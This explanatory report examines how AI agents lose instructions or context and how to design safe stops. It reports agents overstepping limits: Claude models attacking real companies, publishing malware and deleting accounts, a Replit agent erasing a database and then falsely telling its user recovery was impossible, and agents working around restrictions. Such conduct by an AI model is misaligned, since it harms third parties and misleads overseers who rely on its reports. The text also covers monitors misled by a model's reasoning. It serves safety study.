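In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, which gives the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a hidden piece of information to find. The prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

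| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet early on | Published malicious software in a public repository and used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
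| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag on its target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable, and the command to abandon the task failed | Entered an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its text allowance |

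The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs against the same company, bringing the total to seven. Each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests such incidents are rare overall. The search doesn't show how often agents fail when they have both an impossible task and an unexpected route to the internet, because most of the transcripts probably did not combine the two and Anthropic did not report how many did.

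### Failing to notice the loss

Mythos 5 received plenty of evidence that it had left the exercise. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly identified the system as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the results as part of a simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address whether the system was real.

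The method explains part of the gap, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But it doesn't explain the 72%. When outside security scanners installed the malicious software, for example, the model described the scanners as part of a realistic simulation.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after committing to publish the software, the model acknowledged it up to 88% of the time. This fell to about 15% by its 250th action and to close to zero when it published the software around action 1,400. The evidence had not become weaker, so the accumulated context had probably biased how the model interpreted it.

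A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can repeat this mistake, so it isn't an independent check on how the model interprets a cue. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50%.

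An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the context. Anthropic replayed moments close to Mythos 5's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns are very few in a run of almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

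In long tasks, an instruction may disappear altogether. A model can work with only a limited amount of text, so many agents use *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular rule, the rule would have about an even chance of surviving 14 compactions. If the rule were lost, the agent would have no reason to look for it, because the summary would still make sense without it.

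Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported what seems to be a case of this in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and can act through their accounts. She had told it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her confirmation, and this had worked on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, it began deleting emails without her confirmation. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

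Yue said the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This fits the difference between the two inboxes, but it remains her own diagnosis. It also doesn't explain why her later messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, since those were new. They may have reached the agent too late, or it may have received them and carried on, and these two faults would need different repairs.

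### Noticing the loss and improvising

Better detection alone would not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the software and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without the added evidence.

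A single line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet worked much better. The model then never published the software by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Agents will rarely get such a clear statement in real situations, so they have to respond sensibly to doubt.

In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. By the rule in section 1, a 5% chance justifies stopping if wrongly continuing is more than 19 times as harmful as wrongly stopping. At 1%, it would have to be more than 99 times as harmful. Stopping would have wasted a test run, whereas continuing could put malicious software on strangers' computers. The model should therefore probably have stopped even at its lower estimate.

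Opus 4.7 depended on a different precondition, that it had authorisation. It recognised that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when Anthropic asked. But in 75% of answers it also said that it was authorised, mainly because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network and the names matched. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that it had none.

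Anthropic tested the two preconditions separately by changing what the model saw just before it acted.

| Added information | Replays in which the model acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

After the site's notice, most of the remaining actions only read information. The model had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. A monitor for this agent would therefore need to check whether it had permission, while a monitor for Mythos 5 would first need to determine whether the system was real.

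When its target disappeared, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens deciding whether the internet it could reach was genuine, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. It had correctly detected that its target was gone, but it kept looking for another way to complete the task.

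The model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been lucky, since in replays from that moment it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the decisions were closely linked, it might have continued until the session ended. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

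Allowing the model to quit changed its behaviour much more. In another experiment, the model was told that it could end the task with a particular command if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason, and that it would not be penalised. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was down, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

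The experiment combined the command with the promise, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But it does suggest that the model was not determined to continue no matter what. The early Opus 4.6 model had tried to abandon its task when its target became unreachable, and it tried seven more times later in the run. Its exit command didn't work, and it went on to attack an outside system.

Similar behaviour occurred outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the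 real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the September assessment.

Restrictions are hard for an agent to handle because persistence is often useful. When a page fails to load, the user may want the agent to try again or find another public copy, but it would be wrong for the agent to get around a paywall. The agent gets no page in either case, so it has to check why the request failed.

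The October report also covered a form that Claude Haiku 4.5 should not have submitted. Its task was to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police form for tips, and the model submitted an invented claim to have seen someone matching the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

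The instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms in general. The task relied on the assumption that a random page was a harmless place to practise, which was false for this page, but no instruction had gone missing. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Even so, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", and Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

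### Stopping with the damage still in place

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already changed. Suppose an agent is renaming 1,000 files that a program looks up by name, and the agent loses access after 600. The program worked with the old names and would have worked with the new ones after an update, but it can't use a mixture. Stopping immediately avoids further mistakes but leaves the program broken.

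In one of the security incidents, the early Opus 4.6 model changed the settings on an outside system to make it easier to enter, and stopped only because it had used up its text allowance. Ending the session did not restore the settings. In another, the repository removed Mythos 5's software within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes these all belonged to security companies that were checking new software, which limited the harm.

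In July 2025, an agent from the programming company Replit improvised and deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

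In screenshots Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. If this account is accurate, the agent treated an ambiguous empty result as an emergency and ran a command that erased the data. A harmless second query might have shown whether the data was missing or the first query had failed.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. This false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who trusted it might have given up or overwritten the data that remained. After a failure, the person cleaning up often depends on the agent's account of what it did, just as the remote operator in section 2 depends on a stationary car's sensors.

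### Why the causes remain uncertain

The Replit agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model can write a plausible reason for an action even if that reason didn't cause it. "Panicked" is a word people use for such mistakes, and it doesn't identify a fault an engineer could fix.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents and treated them mainly as operational failures, relying on the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic revised this account in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

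Mythos 5 also answered inconsistently when questioned later. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when it was promised that operators would not read the reply. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, these tools found a sign that it internally represented the environment as real. The tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

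The models could not have reached outside systems without the configuration error, but the error doesn't explain what they did there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

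Anthropic found no single cause in training, but its September assessment gives two plausible contributors. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. Like the agent in section 6 that ran past the coin, the model can learn to rely on something that holds throughout training but not afterwards. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by reasoning that the environment was simulated.

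The company also left some tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, which it now considers a mistake. These tasks are impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests that the missing training contributed to the behaviour, although the comparison covers only 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke it.

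### Whether newer models do better

In controlled studies, researchers can create the same loss many times and compare how models respond. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave programming agents tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so the honest response was to report the conflict. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, passed 76% of the tasks this way in one version of the benchmark. It cheated much less when the researchers let it flag the problem and stop, as with Anthropic's exit command.

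Missing information is a related problem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that lacked a necessary fact, rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Larger models were not much better at declining to answer, and additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. These models only answered questions and did not use tools, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be better at recognising when to stop.

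In 2026, Anthropic compared more recent models in two simulated situations. The first was a security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The second involved ordinary software and data work that an agent could not complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its *sandbox*, the restricted area it is supposed to work in.

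| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models generally respected the sandbox more, but the security results didn't improve steadily. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The sandbox results also show that the problem occurs outside exercises that ask a model to attack something.

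Anthropic warns against treating these percentages as rates for ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on a real system, but only if they recognised it as real. Mythos 5 and the internal research model had failed to do so for long periods.

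Replays of the original incidents also gave mixed results. At the point where the internal research model was about to engage its target's neighbours, Mythos 5.1 declined to continue about 75% of the time, while Opus 5 almost always continued. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing malicious software, Opus 5 declined every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time. A model that stops reliably after one kind of failure may therefore continue after another.

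## What would a safe fallback be for a software agent?

Whether a software agent stops safely depends on the state of the files, databases and accounts it was changing, just as whether a car stops safely depends on where it is and what is around it. The agent's equivalent of a minimal risk condition is therefore a state of those systems in which people and other programs can carry on safely until someone deals with the interruption.

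### Four ways to end an interrupted migration

Suppose an online shop has an agent move 10,000 customer accounts from an old database table to a new one. The agent works in batches of 100, at 1,000 accounts a minute. It copies each batch, deletes the originals and emails the customers that their accounts have moved. The website reads only the old table until the agent switches it to the new one at the end. The agent has moved 6,000 accounts and is partway through the next batch when it loses a cue it relies on.

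| Response | Result for the shop | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | At least 6,000 customers can't log in, and one batch is half moved | Nothing |
| Undo the work | The website works as before, but 6,000 emails are now false | Write access and a reliable record of the changes |
| Finish to a consistent checkpoint | The website works with the new table | Write access, and a migration that is still correct |
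| Hand over to a person | Depends on the state at handover and how soon the person acts | Someone who is available and understands the situation |

If the agent stops and a person takes an hour to respond, customers lose a total of 360,000 minutes of access before the repair begins. If the agent undoes its work at the same speed, it takes six minutes and customers lose about 18,000 minutes, because the number of missing accounts falls steadily. If it finishes the work, it takes four minutes and customers lose about 32,000.

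The order changes if the agent discovers that it has been garbling addresses as it copies them. Finishing would damage the remaining 4,000 accounts, and undoing would put garbled addresses back in the old table, so the agent should stop and let someone restore a backup. If it has lost write access, it can't finish or undo. If it has lost an instruction, such as one to leave out closed accounts, undoing is probably safer than finishing.

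Handing over to a person works best after one of the other responses, because that person may be asleep or offline. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) recommends a short summary of what the agent completed, what it undid, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. A detailed log is useful to an investigator months later but hard to act on in a hurry.

In this migration, the data is consistent only at the beginning and the end. If the website could look in both tables, the end of every batch would be a checkpoint, and the agent would never be more than six seconds from one. Better still, the agent could copy all the accounts, switch the website to the new table and only then delete the old one, so that stopping would be safe at almost any moment.

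An agent could also follow the rule that Pek and colleagues use for cars (section 8) and begin a step only if it will still be able to reach a safe state afterwards. The case for applying this rule to software agents rests on the analogy with vehicles.

### Transactions and compensating steps

A database *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent moves each batch in its own transaction and fails partway through one, the database discards that partial batch. One transaction could cover the whole migration, but it would lock the tables for ten minutes. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) pointed out in *Sagas* that long transactions like this delay the shorter and more common ones.

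They proposed the *saga*, a sequence of short transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Each *T*ᵢ has a *compensating transaction* *C*ᵢ to make up for it if the saga can't finish. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ or *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

In the migration, each *T* moves a batch and each *C* moves it back. If batch 61 fails, the system runs *C*₆₀ to *C*₁. The system needs a durable record of completed steps so that it can do this even if the agent crashes.

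Other programs can use the result of each step before the saga finishes. If a marketing program mails catalogues to everyone in the new table, moving the accounts back doesn't recall the catalogues. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

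If the agent uses a language model, its designers must also decide who chooses the compensating steps. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM, which applies sagas to language-model agents, has the model generate these steps when it plans the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may invent the wrong operation or inputs. For a migration, an engineer can write and test the reverse step beforehand, as with the trusted controller in section 5. That is much harder for an open-ended task, where nobody knows the steps in advance.

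*Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one unit. The work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions and keeps certain facts true; otherwise, the system undoes it or compensates for it. In the migration, one such fact could be that every customer appears in the table the website reads.

Bhatia and Neuman show that stopping an agent can harm the user even when stopping is correct. In their example, a user's agent pays a deposit to hold a flat, then asks the letting agency's agent to collect the application documents. The agency's agent demands biometric identification and a full bank history, so a security monitor ends the process. This protects the user's data but forfeits the deposit, without anyone asking the user which loss they preferred.

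Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the compensating step to the permission, because the other company's agent never receives the original plan. No step could recover this deposit, so here they want the system to ask the user before it aborts. They argue for this design but don't test it.

Few agent systems can undo anything yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

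### Repeating an action safely

When a connection drops after the agent sends a command, the agent may not know whether the command took effect. It can safely try again if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an account as moved is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. If the agent sent 6,000 emails, lost the confirmation for 0.5% of them, and resent those, about 30 customers would get the same email twice.

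A common solution is to give each request a unique number, so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a repeat. This is less reliable if a language model rewrites the request, because the second version may differ slightly and look new. The agent's software should therefore save the exact request and its number before sending it. The receiving system must also check for repeated numbers. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents, but doesn't guarantee that every outside action happens exactly once.

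### Permissions that run out

A person who wants to stop an agent may be unable to reach it, as Summer Yue found when her agent was deleting her emails. A permission that expires unless someone renews it would end even if no stop message reached the agent.

Gray and Cheriton (1989) developed this idea in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of shared files. A *lease* gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. If the server can't reach the holder, it only has to wait until the lease ends. In their tests, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep the copies consistent by about 90%, compared with checking at every access.

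The holder has to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks. If the server grants a term *t*ₛ, the usable time is

*t*_c = max(0, *t*ₛ − *d* − *ε*),

where *d* is the time the lease takes to arrive and *ε* is the allowance for clock error. Suppose the migration agent has a 30-second lease, *d* is 0.5 seconds and *ε* is 1.5 seconds. It then has 28 usable seconds. If it starts a six-second batch only when there is time to finish it, it can move at most four more batches after the last renewal.

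An expired lease can also leave the agent unable to restore thousands of accounts missing from the website. Permission to undo the work should therefore last longer than permission to continue it, and a separate program could hold the undo permission in case the agent has failed.

Expiry works only if the database refuses commands that lack a valid lease. More generally, a system can refuse any action unless it can confirm that someone has explicitly permitted it. In the case described in section 9, Claude Opus 4.7 decided that it was authorised to attack a company partly because it could reach the company's site. A gateway that refused by default would have blocked access to the site unless it was on an approved list. Bhatia and Neuman describe a broad consensus that ordinary code outside the model should make the final check on whether an action is permitted.

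| Method | What it does in the migration | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Discards a partly moved batch | Anything outside the database, such as an email |
| Saga | Moves completed batches back | What people or programs did with the results in the meantime |
| Idempotent action | Makes it safe to try again after a lost reply | An action that was wrong the first time |
| Expiring permission | Stops the work when nobody renews it | Everything done before it expired |
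| Refusal by default | Blocks steps that nobody approved | Earlier steps, and it may block the repair too |

Compensation for an outside action is often partial. A shop can send a correction after a mistaken email, but customers may already have acted on the first one. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* gives bank transfers and shipping as examples of processes that a system can't simply undo and forget. A bank may return a mistaken payment, but the sender can't count on it.

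### Checking before an irreversible step

An agent should leave irreversible steps until as late as it can. In the migration, it could send the emails after the website has switched over, and delete the old table last. Before the deletion, its software could run these checks:

1. Read the original instruction again and confirm that it covers deleting the table.
2. Confirm that this is the database the instruction names.
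3. Compare the two tables with a fresh query to confirm that all the accounts match.
4. Confirm that a recent backup exists and that someone has successfully restored it.
5. Confirm that the permission is still valid.

If a check fails or returns nothing, the agent keeps the table and asks. This would have helped in the Replit case, where the agent reportedly treated an empty result as an emergency. The data could also change between the check and the deletion, so the database should do both in one transaction.

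*POLAR* describes a system that compares an agent's planned tool calls with the current state before they run. The tested version doesn't simulate the full state that the calls would produce, so it may miss a harmful result. *POLAR* also cites a definition from planning research, in which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. Whether an action counts as reversible depends on what the description of the state includes. If it includes only the shop's outbox, deleting a sent email seems to reverse the sending, even though the customer has already read the email.

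An agent can check some conditions definitively, such as whether a payment is within its limit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that it can only estimate whether an action matches the user's intentions, and that the confidence required should depend mainly on whether the action is reversible. The size of the harm also matters. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but nearly harmless, while a reversible change that shuts down a hospital's records for an hour could be disastrous. The rule in section 1 takes the size of the harm into account. If wrongly deleting the table is 999 times as harmful as wrongly waiting, the agent should wait whenever the chance that deleting is wrong exceeds 0.1%.

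### Keeping instructions outside the shortened text

Checking the original instruction works only if the agent can still find it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's situation with a different model. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Once compaction had summarised the conversation, they told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions.

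The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions that lost the instruction and 8% of those that kept it. This makes Yue's explanation more plausible but can't confirm what happened in her case.

The team then had a small language model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of standing instructions, which the software added after each summary. In tests on three kinds of long conversation, the list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries by the comparison models kept 1% to 12% on average. When a model then had to choose between two actions, it followed the instruction at least 93% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it, close to chance.

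More advanced models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and nearly two from the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

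They also examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions.

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |

An agent can often work out what to build by rereading its files, but a rule about what to leave alone may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found that compaction often made little difference to benchmark scores, so a test of task success can miss the loss of such a rule. They don't blame compaction for the cheating they observed, which began before the first compaction.

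Storing an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For a rule such as "ask before deleting", it is safer to make the email system block deletions until the user approves them.

### Training agents with failing tools

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) interferes with an agent's tools during simulated customer-service tasks. In some tasks the original tool works if the agent tries again, and in others the agent has to switch to a different tool. In the rest, every route is blocked, so the agent should stop and pass the problem to a person. Sometimes a failing tool returns an error message, and sometimes it returns old, incomplete or false data without warning.

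They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and tool failures lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 47 percentage points. They then tried two remedies on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One added notes to its prompt about which tools could replace each other and how often recovery had worked. The other was reinforcement learning with failing tools. On 402 new tasks, the model had these success rates:

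| Version | Success with failing tools |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20% |
| With recovery notes | 37% |
| After training, without notes | 26% |
| After training, with notes | 41% |

When the tools worked, all four versions succeeded about 64% of the time. The notes helped most when a tool gave a clear error. When a tool returned false facts, the notes alone lowered success from 34% to 29%, while training and notes together raised it to 40%.

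These results cover retrying and switching, but not stopping. The training included impossible tasks but gave no reward for recognising them. Chen and colleagues left that reward out because it might teach the model to give up too soon.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and 0.5 for stopping when the task is impossible. If it thinks the task is impossible with probability *q*, and would finish a possible task with probability *c*, stopping earns more on average when 0.5*q* > *c*(1 − *q*). A capable agent with *c* = 0.8 should stop when *q* exceeds 62%, but a weak one with *c* = 0.2 should stop when it exceeds 29%. The weak agent would therefore abandon many tasks that a better agent could finish.

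Other tests also focus on whether a system can continue its task. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained models to use tools, then removed the tools and gave the models school mathematics problems. Their scores stayed within 0.3 points of what they were before training. This is graceful degradation for answering questions, but an agent that loses access to a database halfway through changing it can't repair the database by reasoning.

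### When agents leave a problem to one another

A company may divide a migration among several agents, so that one copies accounts, another updates the website and a third sends emails. If the copying agent stops in a way that is safe for its own part, the others may carry on without anyone checking whether customers can log in.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of gap in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

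With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other models. It did not consistently grow with capability. In a second task, limiting misinformation in news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Having them review one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, was more effective. The best results came from also having the manager write a safety document for everyone.

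| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Extra cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

The last column suggests that the lead worked mainly by making someone check the whole program, while the document made the agents' individual decisions more cautious. This evidence is indirect, because a language model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts and already had access to each program's results. In the news task, the same behaviour explained less of the gap. A higher score also isn't always better, since a program that treats every patient would catch every case.

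Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks with conflicting goals rather than lost cues. Even so, a migration team could reasonably apply the result by giving one agent responsibility for the whole shop's data and the authority to pause the other agents and start the undo.

### What researchers have tested

| Proposal | Evidence for software agents |
|---|---|
| Store instructions separately | Tested in three kinds of conversation, with large gains |
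| Train with failing tools | Tested for retrying and switching, but not for learning to stop |
| Name a safety lead | Tested on Claude teams, but not after a lost cue |
| Use transactions, sagas and idempotent actions | Established in ordinary software, with less evidence when a model chooses the steps |
| Use expiring permissions | Tested for shared files, and carried over to agents by analogy |
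| Attach the compensating step to the permission | Argued for, but not tested |
| Start a step only if a safe state stays within reach | Proved for cars under stated assumptions, and carried over by analogy |

### Objections to frequent stops and questions

If the migration agent asked before every batch, the shop's staff would have to approve 100 requests, and Bhatia and Neuman warn that too many requests train users to approve everything. The agent could instead ask once before it starts and once before it deletes the old table, because it can undo most of the steps in between. A shared outage could still make many agents ask at once, as it did with Waymo's cars, so the operator should group requests with the same cause and let one person answer them together.

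Frequent halts could also make agents useless. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping needlessly at each step will do so at least once in 87% of 200-step tasks. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models often treat a temporary fault as a permanent obstacle instead of trying again. An agent can avoid many of these halts by repeating idempotent actions a limited number of times, then trying an approved alternative. It can save its stricter checks for the few steps it can't undo.

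Making mistakes easy to undo might also encourage developers to let agents guess more often. Bhatia and Neuman present this danger as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in such systems. They suggest recording every undo against the agent that caused it, even when no harm remains.

Some tasks can't wait for an answer. An agent renewing a prescription may have to act before the pharmacy closes, and one defending a network may have only seconds to block an attack. The user can decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody replies, such as blocking the suspicious connection for an hour and then restoring it. Choosing a default is harder when both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. An advance instruction to renew the prescription may also be out of date if the doctor has since changed the dose, so the agent should check the current record before sending the request.
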